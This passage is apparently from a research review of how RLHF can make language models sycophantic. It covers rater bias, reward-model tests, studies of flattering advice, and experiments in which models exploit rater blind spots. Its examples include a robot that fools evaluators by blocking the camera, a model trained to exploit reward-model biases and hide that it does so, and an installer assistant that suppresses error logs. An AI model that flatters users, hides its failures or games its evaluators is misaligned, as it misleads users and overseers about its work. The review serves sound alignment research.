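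Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a gap of 0.01 would give the same percentages as a gap of 0.85. In this setting, a tiny bias does as much damage as a large one. Assuming a single reward for each group exaggerates the effect. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 1, the groups would overlap, and best-of-2 would agree 27% of the time instead of 36%.

### From the raters' choices to the reward

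Optimization can magnify a tilt in the reward but cannot create one, so Shapira and colleagues next looked for the source of the tilt in the comparisons. Their measure of rater bias uses only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects her. For each pair, they convert the share of raters who would choose the agreeing response into a score gap by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average of these gaps. If raters choose agreement 70% of the time in every pair, the statistic is 0.85.

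The fourth theorem states that the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this statistic is positive, provided that some set of scores reproduces the raters' choices. The proof also shows that the statistic equals the mean reward gap, so the reward model reproduces the raters' leaning in full.

Shapira and colleagues proved that agreement can win any share of comparisons short of 100% and still receive a lower average reward than correction. Suppose 80% of agreeing responses win 65% of their comparisons with corrections, and the other 20%, perhaps because they are curt or confusing, win only 5%. Agreement wins 53% of all mixed comparisons, but a 5% share corresponds to a reward gap of −2.94, so the average gap is −0.09, slightly in favour of correction. Optimization can still increase agreement despite its lower average reward, because it discards the bad agreeing responses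 first. At strength 1, agreement in this example would rise from 20% to 27% of responses.

Real choices may not fit any set of scores. Shapira and colleagues give an example with two agreeing responses and two corrections. Raters usually prefer agreeing response B to correction D (98%), D to correction C (94%), and C to B (64%). No scores can represent this cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model can only approximate it. The bias statistic is 0.32 in favour of agreement, but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07. The fifth theorem gives conditions that rule out such a reversal. If all the actual and predicted shares lie between 10% and 90%, a statistic of 0.85 guarantees that the rewards favour agreement as long as the model's predictions miss the true shares by less than about 7.7 percentage points on average.

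These theorems apply to whatever the reward contains and do not depend on a theory of human error. If raters really did value agreement at 0.85, the rise from 20% to 95% would be a success. Shapira and colleagues call the leaning a bias because they restrict the analysis to prompts in which the user's belief is false, which is itself a judgment about what raters ought to want. They conclude that sycophancy is a feature of the preference distribution "rather than a failure of the reward modeling process". According to the 2018 objection, the mistake is instead to treat that distribution as a statement of values.

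### Tilts in actual reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a false belief. They used questions from SycophancyEval, a set of prompts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2024). The questions come from existing trivia and common-misconception tests with known answers. Some prompts add a hesitant guess, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

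For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 responses. A hidden instruction told the model to support the user's view in 64 of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the responses. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the average agreeing response scored higher than the average correction. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar across the three reward models, so larger ones did no better in this size range.

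The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicted how responses would change under optimization. They sorted prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-N with a different language model, using the same reward model to pick the winner. As N grew, the selected response became more sycophantic on prompts with a tilt towards agreement and less sycophantic on prompts with a tilt towards correction. This result is partly expected, because a reward model that scores agreeing responses higher will tend to select them. The test was informative mainly because the tilt was measured on scripted responses from one model and still held for ordinary responses from another.

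The title of the paper can therefore give the wrong impression, because optimization reduces sycophancy on the 60% to 70% of prompts where the reward model favoured correction. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, likewise interprets the result to mean that RLHF does not amplify sycophancy uniformly and that the direction of the shift depends on the bias in the comparison data.

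Optimization can raise the overall rate of agreement even when only a minority of prompts are tilted towards it. Suppose that 35% of prompts have a gap of 0.85 towards agreement, the other 65% have an equal gap towards correction, and the base policy agrees 20% of the time on all of them. At strength 1, overall agreement falls slightly, to 19%. It rises to 28% at strength 3 and 33% at strength 5, because agreement has much more room to rise from 20% than to fall. As strength increases further, the overall rate approaches 35%, the share of tilted prompts. A base policy that began at 50% would therefore become less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues found a higher overall rate in a public model trained with reinforcement learning than in the model it started from, but comparing two finished models does not show that the measured tilts caused the difference.

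The 30% to 40% figure has some weaknesses. The instruction to support the user changes the style of a response as well as its content, making it warmer and more confident. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding partly to that style, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Not every prompt contains a false belief. One of the three whose scores they plotted asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. The answer keys can also be unreliable. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), which took its questions from a sycophancy test built on the same trivia collection, TriviaQA, reports that a check against primary web sources could not confirm 15 of 144 answers. Commercial developers often use much larger, private reward models, and their tilt could be smaller or greater.

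### Does it matter who wrote the prompt?

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may prefer the more supportive answer out of consideration for the user, without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and prefer the answer that confirms it, which they call self-agreement. In the second case, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, as with a thumbs-up button, because a prompt that reveals a misconception then always goes to a rater who has it. They call this setup author-coupled labelling and conjecture that it produces more sycophantic rewards and policies than labelling by independent raters.

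They did not test the conjecture, and no published study appears to have tested it directly. A good test would show the same pairs of responses to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers. If 70% of prompt writers and 60% of strangers chose the agreeing response, the score gaps would be 0.85 and 0.41, and having written the prompt would account for the difference of 0.44. The test would not show how much of that difference is error, because prompt writers know what they meant and may sometimes have good reasons to prefer an answer that a stranger would reject.

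The closest evidence is indirect. Sharma and colleagues found that independent raters also sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one, so raters judging replies to their own messages cannot be the whole cause. They also found that matching the user's views helped to predict which response won in hh-rlhf, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The crowdworkers who chose between those responses had also written the messages, so the finding cannot separate consideration for the user from a preference for agreement with their own views.

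Other work covers only one side of the comparison. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for measuring how sycophantic people find a response, and relies on outside observers. It acknowledges that people who are not being flattered may notice flattery more easily, and recommends comparing the two perspectives. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants read about a hypothetical conflict in one experiment and discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot in another. Neither experiment was designed to compare how authors and strangers label the same responses.

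*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to clean ratings collected from users by showing them responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often, while careless users choose at random, so developers can estimate each user's attentiveness and keep only the attentive users' labels. This is again an error model in which mistakes are random. A user who reads carefully and consistently prefers to be told that she is right could pass the filter, and removing careless users might even give her preference more weight.

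### Errors that the raters did not make

Optimization can also go wrong when raters have no bias. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it will overrate some responses by accident. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the result as a policy that exploits the reward model's idiosyncrasies. This is usually called reward overoptimization.

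Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard study of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for huge numbers of human ratings, they let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the raters. It labelled pairs of responses, always choosing the one to which it gave the higher score, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy while tracking the gold score, which a developer with human raters can never see. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For best-of-N they fitted the gain in gold reward with the formula

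gain = d × (a − c × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and c are constants for a given proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2c) and declines after that. Reinforcement learning moved further from the starting point than best-of-N did to reach the same gain, and it also took longer to overoptimize. In their setup, a KL penalty allowed the policy to reach a higher proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score.

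A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why average quality peaks and then falls as optimization gets stronger. A model gives three responses with probabilities 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward combines quality with a spurious score that is high for the third response, giving rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Applying the exponential reweighting to these numbers raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.82 at strength 10, because the policy moves from the second response to the first. At strength 200 the third response dominates and average quality drops to 0.55. The reward ranks the two common responses correctly and errs only on the one that was rare before training.

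Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later connected the location of the peak to the amount of data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the gold-model setup with up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidate responses per prompt, and found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, 500 times as much data would increase it by only about 40%. The pattern persisted, with a slightly worse fit, when they added random errors following the Bradley-Terry model, which flipped about a third of the labels. In their theory, the distance developers can safely optimize grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

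The main practical difference between overoptimization and a bias in the raters is that more comparisons correct the accidental errors of a reward model and let developers optimize further, but with a biased rater pool they only confirm the 0.85. Overoptimization also begins after a period of real improvement, whereas a positive mean reward gap pushes the policy the wrong way from the first step. Developers could distinguish the two problems by asking the original raters to judge the optimized responses. The raters would be disappointed if the problem were overoptimization, because the reward model no longer predicts their choices, but if it were their own bias they would approve, and by their ratings the training would have worked.

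The two problems can occur together. In the example of the charming responses, the score of 3 could be an accident of the reward model or an accurate record of what raters like. Limiting the distance from the base policy also gives less protection than it appears to, because if rewards have heavy tails, meaning extreme scores are not vanishingly rare, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) calls this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and proposes a different distance penalty that rules it out under certain conditions on the tails.

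### What the theorems leave out

Shapira and colleagues derived their results for an idealized version of RLHF. The main simplifications are these:

- The reward model has unlimited data and can assign any score to any response. A real one has to generalize from limited comparisons, and it may learn a general habit of rewarding agreement from some prompts and apply it to prompts where raters would have preferred correction.
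- The policy reaches the exact optimum separately for every prompt. A real policy is a single network, so training on one prompt changes its responses to others, and training usually stops before it reaches the optimum.
- Each response either agrees or corrects in the theorems about raters. Actual responses often hedge, change the subject or agree by what they leave out, which would also make it hard to apply the penalty on agreement that the paper proposes.
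- The average of the exponential weights is finite, which fails for some heavy-tailed rewards.
- The link from raters to behaviour runs through the mean reward gap, so it holds for weak optimization. For strong optimization the theorems require the whole distribution of rewards, which the raters' average leaning does not determine.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that limited data and imperfect optimization could alter the predicted effects. The direction of the shift depends on a sign that has to be measured for each reward model and kind of prompt, and that sign depends on how real raters respond to flattery.

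## What raters and users prefer when an answer flatters them

The theorems don't settle whether real raters favour agreement, and the 2018 objection applies only if they favour it by mistake. We can't tell from reward models whether favouring agreement is a mistake or a real preference, so we have to study the people themselves.

Most of the direct evidence comes from two projects. Sharma and colleagues analysed crowdworkers' choices in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, whose results date from 2023. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and five colleagues, is about people who seek advice. It appeared as a preprint in October 2025, and *Science* published it with a further experiment on 26 March 2026.

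### Which responses crowdworkers choose

Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs of responses at random from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, the dataset in which crowdworkers chose between replies to their own messages. For each pair, OpenAI's model GPT-4 answered a list of questions, such as which response was more truthful, which was more assertive, and which agreed better with the beliefs the user had expressed. The answers became 23 features, each coded +1, −1 or 0 for no difference. The researchers then fitted a weight α for each feature φ:

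P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap split into named parts. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices left out of its training data, compared with roughly 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the strongest predictors of which response was preferred. It remained near the top when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or dropped one of the other features, although assertiveness was sometimes a stronger predictor. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

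A single feature changed the chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. That corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, whereas the gap in the 70% example was 0.85. If the base policy agrees 20% of the time, a gap of 0.24 would raise agreement to 34% at optimization strength 3 and 45% at strength 5, compared with 76% and 95% for a gap of 0.85. The true gap could be somewhat larger, because the regression starts by assuming that every feature matters little, which pulls its estimates towards zero.

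The weight on agreement also measures which of two responses people prefer when the two are equal in every other respect, including truthfulness. Preferring the one that fits the user's outlook may then be sensible. A vegetarian who asks for a recipe should get one without meat, and GPT-4 would have counted that as agreement, since the question it answered grouped "preferences, biases, and beliefs" together. When the agreeing answer is false and the alternative is true, the weights on agreement and truthfulness favour different answers. The regression therefore shows that crowdworkers lean towards agreement, but not that they prefer false agreement to a correction.

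### Persuasive answers to false beliefs

To test false agreement, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular falsehoods, and from a podcast that debunks health claims. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one researcher checked them. The team sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability of being true that Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, assigned to each. "Sound can travel through a vacuum" was among the easiest, while the hardest included the beliefs that the sun looks yellow from space and that Georgia grows the most peaches in the United States.

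In each test a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. There were three kinds of reply:

- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right"
- a correction that explained why the user was wrong
- a sycophantic paragraph that argued for the misconception, written by a model with instructions to deceive subtly

Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic paragraph above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This number looks worse than it is, because the paragraph was a developed argument and the bare correction was a single sentence. The sycophantic paragraph usually lost to corrections that included an explanation, but it won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. It also had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers used another reward model to choose the best of 4,096 attempts, in order to imitate a very capable flatterer. Claude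 2 had supplied the difficulty ratings, so it is not surprising that its reward model did worst on the hardest items.

Sharma and colleagues had five crowdworkers without internet access compare each sycophantic paragraph with a correction that included an explanation, for 1,330 judgments in all. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers charted the results by difficulty instead of giving an overall percentage, and they described the share of judgments favoring the sycophantic paragraph as "non-negligible".

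They suggested combining the preferences of more people as one remedy. How well this works depends on how often each person errs. If each of five workers independently picks the false answer 40% of the time, a majority picks it 32% of the time. If each picks it 60% of the time, a majority picks it 68% of the time, so voting makes the result worse.

The misconception in this experiment was the user's, not the crowdworkers', and the false paragraphs offered arguments rather than compliments, so the crowdworkers were most likely persuaded. Their error is a blind spot, and a rater who could look up the answer would presumably change her vote. But the experiment does not show that people chose the paragraph because it agreed with the user, since every prompt contained the user's belief. To test that, Sharma and colleagues would have needed to show some workers the same two replies without the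 user's belief.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also measured how much the reward model's errors matter when developers optimize against it. For each of the hardest misconceptions, it drew 4,096 responses from the deceptive model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. About 75% of the kept responses were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that picks a truthful response whenever there is one. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful response was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

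On ordinary prompts, selecting responses with Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. The researchers drew up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, then kept the one the reward model scored highest. The selected responses were more likely to praise arguments that the user liked, but less likely to adopt the user's wrong answers or repeat a false attribution of a poem. Some forms of sycophancy also increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while others did not.

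In one variation, the researchers inserted a short exchange before scoring in which the user asks for the truth and the assistant agrees to provide it. The same reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic responses. This suggests that ignorance was not the whole problem, since the model evidently had some ability to favour accurate answers and did so more when the user seemed to want them. We cannot attribute all of its bias towards sycophancy to human raters, however, because Anthropic had trained it on AI judgments of harmlessness as well as human judgments of helpfulness.

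### How much more than people do chatbots affirm?

Many people consult chatbots about matters that have no correct answer. Cheng and colleagues use the term social sycophancy for affirming the user herself, including her actions and self-image. A chatbot can do this even while disagreeing with her. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts her but also flatters her.

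The study covered 11 models, tested from March to August 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven models with publicly available weights. Newer models may behave differently. GPT-4o, one of the 11, also judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The endorsement rate is the percentage of replies that explicitly endorsed the user's action, out of those that explicitly endorsed or explicitly objected to it.

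| Material | Items | Human endorsement rate | Average model endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest conduct | 6,560 | no human answers | 47% |

The human advice came from highly rated Reddit comments and professional columnists. The Reddit posts in the second row come from a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The community blamed the poster, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

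Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as AI affirming users' actions 49% more often than humans did, a figure that news reports and other papers have repeated. The 49 is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. For personal advice, the counts in the appendix of the 2025 preprint give a human rate of 39.1% and model rates between 77% and 94%, with an average of 87.4%. That is a gap of 48 points, or a relative increase of more than 120%. The 49 appears to be the average of the gaps in the three rows, 48, 51 and 47. If so, the last gap treats the human rate as zero, although nobody collected human answers to those statements.

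The second gap is also measured from zero, but only because the researchers selected posts that the community had condemned. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time, but they had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have given about the same rate. The result shows that the models did not share the community's view of these posts. To show that they favour the person who asks, we would also need to know how often they condemn posters whom the community cleared. When the researchers let the models answer freely, they sided with the poster 56% of the time.

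The advice results are the most useful of the three, though the endorsement rate leaves out a lot of answers. GPT-4o classed between 57% and 86% of each model's replies, and 68% of the human ones, as neutral or only implicitly supportive, and the researchers excluded these because human annotators could not classify them reliably. If we count every reply, the preprint's figures work out as follows:

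- People explicitly endorsed the user's conduct in 12% of replies and objected to it in 19%.
- The models endorsed it in 25% of replies on average and objected in 3%.

The models endorse about twice as often as people, though two of the smaller ones, Mistral-7B and Qwen, are no more likely to endorse than people are. The larger difference is that the models hardly ever object. Reddit commenters may object too readily, and Cheng and colleagues did not present the human rate as the ideal. They reported that their results for the Reddit disputes held up when they used crowdworkers' verdicts instead of the community's.

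### What flattery does to people, and how they rate it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first (804 people), participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes in which the community had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either cleared or blamed them, written in a warm or a machine-like style. In the second (801 people), participants read the machine-like replies and were told, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written them.

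The third experiment (800 people) concerned real disputes. Participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to regard the participant's conduct either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales (trust had an additional zero). The table gives the estimated effect of the affirming reply compared with the disapproving one, in points:

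| Outcome | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Perceived quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
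| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

Willingness to repair combines apologising, doing something to make things better, and changing one's own behaviour. Affirmation reduced it by 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments. Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined dispute. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. These messages are the closest the experiments come to measuring behaviour, since the other results are stated intentions.

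The effects barely changed when the researchers controlled for age, personality, attitudes to AI and other traits. A bias that most people share will not cancel out when developers recruit a more varied pool of raters for training.

Participants in the live chat did not rate the affirming chatbot much higher than the disapproving one. If ratings follow a bell curve, the published margin of error implies that a randomly chosen participant's rating of the affirming chatbot would be higher than another's rating of the disapproving one about 59% of the time. This is close to the 56% from the crowdworkers' choices, although each live-chat participant saw only one chatbot.

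The comparison had no neutral condition, a serious weakness that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The live chat compared a flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of everyone, whatever they had done, and the researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous disputes in which either party might be right. Someone could prefer the flattering chatbot to this one without having a taste for flattery. We also can't tell how much of the 1.03 came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues found neutral replies hard to construct because readers often took them as tacit approval.

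The imagined disputes are a better test because the community's verdict gives some reason to think the disapproving reply was right. But that reply could be harsh. In a dispute over a pregnancy announced at a family gathering three weeks after a relative's miscarriage, the machine-like version called the decision poorly thought out and added that such insensitivity probably explained why the relative was not close to the family. In the warm version, which spoke as an honest friend would, the advantage of affirmation in perceived quality fell from 0.64 to 0.22 points, according to the preprint's regressions. This drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, people object more to how correction is usually delivered than to correction itself.

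### Confidence, warmth, and the state of the rater

Raters also reward qualities other than agreement that are separate from an answer's substance. In Sharma and colleagues' regression, assertiveness predicted crowdworkers' choices about as well as agreement did. The question GPT-4 answered when labelling responses defined assertive ones as confident or forceful ones that "may not adequately express nuance", so a preference for them rewards the policy for sounding surer than it should. The list of features included concision but not length. If raters like long answers, that preference would have appeared in the regression as a preference for something that tends to accompany length, such as being informative.

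The experiments on advice separate tone from content, which the tests of reward models in the previous section could not do. A warm style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, whereas affirming them had a large effect on both. So agreement appeals to people at least partly because of its content.

Cheng and colleagues also found that participants rated the same replies 0.64 points higher in quality, and trusted the adviser's integrity 1.09 points more, when they believed a person had written them. The belief did not significantly change how much the replies swayed participants. Raters in RLHF know they are judging a machine, so this bias probably doesn't affect their comparisons, but it shows that ratings depend on more than the quality of the text.

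Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that the raters' working conditions could be another source of bias. Their idea is that long exposure to stressful or distressing material changes what a person rewards, perhaps in favour of replies that offer immediate emotional validation. In their notation, each score depends on the rater's state s, and the reward model learns from the average over states:

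P(A preferred to B) = average over s of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A(s) − r_B(s))))

Suppose that half of all judgments come from rested raters, who are indifferent between a measured reply and a soothing one, and half from strained raters, who choose the soothing one 70% of the time. The soothing reply then wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher for everybody. If the strain is constant, raters who work under the same conditions will also agree, so the usual checks for disagreement would miss the effect.

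This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have published definitions, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain concerns workers who label harmful content, and that less of it covers people who rank chatbot replies. Their account would also need separate evidence of error, because a tired person may sincerely want comfort.

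### Is liking flattery a mistake?

People who enjoy being affirmed are right that they enjoy it. Suppose a woman quarrels with her brother, tells a chatbot about it, feels better and rates the reply highly. On this view, the error term b in r = v + b is zero. The reward model has estimated her preference correctly, and a policy that affirms her is doing what she wants. Chatbots affirm people more than Reddit commenters do because users like it, and there is no error to model.

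The experiments give this objection some support. Participants rated the affirming reply higher and wanted to come back to it, as we would expect if the comfort were a real benefit. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no number of such ratings could refute the objection. Answering it requires evidence about what people would endorse with full information and time to think.

The objection is weak for factual questions. The crowdworkers who chose a false paragraph about health or physics were judging on someone else's behalf, had no belief to defend, and could not check the claim. Few of them would likely stand by their choice after learning that the paragraph was false. This shows that human comparisons contain systematic errors that grow with the difficulty of the question, though it does not link those errors to agreement in particular.

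Personal advice is a harder case, and one reply is that users do not know they are being flattered. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, 7% of participants who talked to the affirming chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to the disapproving one, a difference well within chance. Some people therefore thought that a chatbot instructed to side with them was impartial. If such a user values the reply as an honest opinion, her rating rests on a false belief, much like the person in Steinhardt and Evans's example who takes a useless drug because she thinks it works. In the experiment that varied the source, people who thought their adviser more objective were more strongly affected by its affirmation. But only a small minority in the live chat mentioned objectivity, and the others may have known that they were being humoured.

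Another reply is that a user who is pleased with an answer today may wish next month that someone had told her to apologise. Such regret would be the most direct evidence of error, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure it, because participants gave their ratings immediately after reading the reply or ending the chat. At the end of the live study, the researchers told participants that the chatbot's stance had been assigned in advance, but did not ask for new ratings. The preprint conjectures that preferences may change once people can see the sycophancy, just as people lose trust in a confidant whose praise turns out to be insincere. That is plausible, but lower trust does not always mean less influence. Participants who knew that an AI had written their reply trusted it less but were swayed just as much.

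The third reply is that ratings miss some harms because users don't connect them to the advice. The affirming chatbot prompted participants to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages. A user who hears only her own side becomes more certain of it and doesn't apologise. If her brother stops calling, she is more likely to blame him than a conversation she had weeks earlier. The experiments support the first steps of this explanation, but the researchers didn't follow participants over time, so we don't know whether their relationships suffered.

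This reply also mixes harm to the user with harm to other people. If the user would rather have made up with her brother, her rating was an error by her own standard. If she would choose the comfort even with full knowledge of the cost, her brother has been wronged, but the learner is right about what she wants. A developer would still have good moral reasons to refuse to build a chatbot that gives her this comfort, but those reasons would not come from a better model of human mistakes. Cheng and colleagues describe the loss of willingness to make amends as a harm to both society and the user, but only the harm to the user bears on the 2018 objection.

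A follow-up experiment could separate these cases. The researchers would tell participants how the chatbot had been set up, give them the other person's account of the dispute, and ask them to rate the replies again, both then and a month later. If the share favouring the affirming reply fell from, say, 59% on the day to 35% at the end, much of the original preference would look like error. But a participant who never apologised and has lost a friend over it has a motive to insist that the advice was good, so her later rating could be less reliable than her first.

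## Training experiments in which models exploit what raters miss

Studies of people's ratings show what raters reward, but not what a model learns to do when trained on those ratings. Several research groups have therefore trained models on fallible judgments and then measured the results by a better standard.

The best-known early case, which was accidental, appears in OpenAI's 2017 post introducing the work of Christiano and colleagues. Human evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot trying to grasp an object and judged its attempts. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The evaluators' mistake came from the camera angle rather than carelessness, and a second camera might have prevented it.

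While the robot was trying out movements, its hand presumably passed in front of the object now and then. The evaluators preferred those clips, so training made the movement more common, without the robot needing a plan to deceive anyone.

### Blind spots and faulty tests

A policy can also earn high scores from an automatic measure through obviously wrong behaviour, which developers can reject before repairing the measure. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) mentions a boat in a video game that kept circling to hit the same target, and a summarising program that scored well on a standard automatic measure while writing barely readable text.

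Developers may share the raters' blind spots, in which case their own spot checks would miss the same errors. Wen and colleagues add that a policy finds it harder to fool people than to fool an automatic measure. It trains on the automatic score and never receives the evaluators' verdicts, so it can fool them only with tricks that also work outside training.

In RLHF, it is hard to tell whether a policy is exploiting the raters' errors or the reward model's, because the policy is trained on the reward model's scores rather than directly on the raters' judgments. As with overoptimization, developers can find out by showing the optimized responses to people. Experiments in which a model exploits only a reward model therefore provide little evidence about human error. For example, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released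 a model that they had deliberately trained to exploit known biases of reward models and conceal that it does so, in order to test auditing methods.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The robot's evaluators judged a video, not the grasp itself. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in general when raters see only part of what happened. In their model, the rater forms a belief about the part she cannot see and then rates what she expects the whole to be worth. Each piece of behaviour therefore has a true value and an apparent value, which is the value the rater would expect from what she sees. Where the apparent value is higher, the difference is the overestimation error, and where it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. Averaged over everything a policy does,

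apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

With unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects the policy with the highest apparent value, as long as what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Suppose the truly best policy does not look best to the rater. The selected policy then has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one. By the equation, it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

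Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation", meaning that results are made to look better than they are. They call the reduction in underestimation "overjustification" if the policy sacrifices true value to achieve it. In their example of overjustification, a doctoral student has an hour a week with an adviser. Reporting on last week's work would take fifteen minutes, but the student spends the whole hour proving how much was done and leaves no time to plan what comes next.

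They work through both failures with an AI assistant that installs software. The assistant has installed a driver and can now stop, or it can try to install a second package that may fail. It can run that installation normally, so that any error appears in the log, or it can suppress the error messages. The rater sees only the log. The values are as follows:

- stopping after the driver: 1
- installing the second package successfully: 11
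- trying and failing, with the error in the log: −4
- trying and failing, with the error hidden: −5, because the user dislikes concealment

A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping, so the rater has to guess which happened. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure, she values a silent log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. She then values a hidden attempt at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 5.7 on average, although its true value is 3. The table compares this trusting rater with a suspicious one, who puts the chance of a hidden failure behind a silent log at 90% and judges an installation that succeeds only 20% of the time.

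| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, trusting rater | True value, 20% success | Apparent value, suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries, with errors in the log | 3.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 3.0 | 5.7 | −1.8 | −1.3 |

With the trusting rater, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. With the suspicious rater, it selects an open attempt that will probably fail, because stopping quietly looks like a cover-up to that rater. This is overjustification, and it leaves the user 2 points worse off. With these values, RLHF favors hiding errors unless the rater thinks a silent log has at least an 83% chance of concealing a failure. Lang and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated rater, and the policies stopped hiding errors at exactly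 the predicted level of suspicion.

Missing information leads to error only when the rater also has wrong beliefs about the assistant. If she knew exactly how it behaves and reasoned perfectly about what she cannot see, the apparent value would equal the true value. For example, if she knew that the assistant always tries and always hides failures, she would read a silent log as a failure. Real raters can hardly have exact beliefs about a policy that training keeps changing.

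These results fit the 2018 objection closely. Standard RLHF treats the rater's verdict as a judgment of what happened, but she is judging what she thinks happened, and the error model has no term for the difference. Knowing her beliefs exactly would not always be enough to correct this. In the example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so no number of comparisons can show how she values each outcome.

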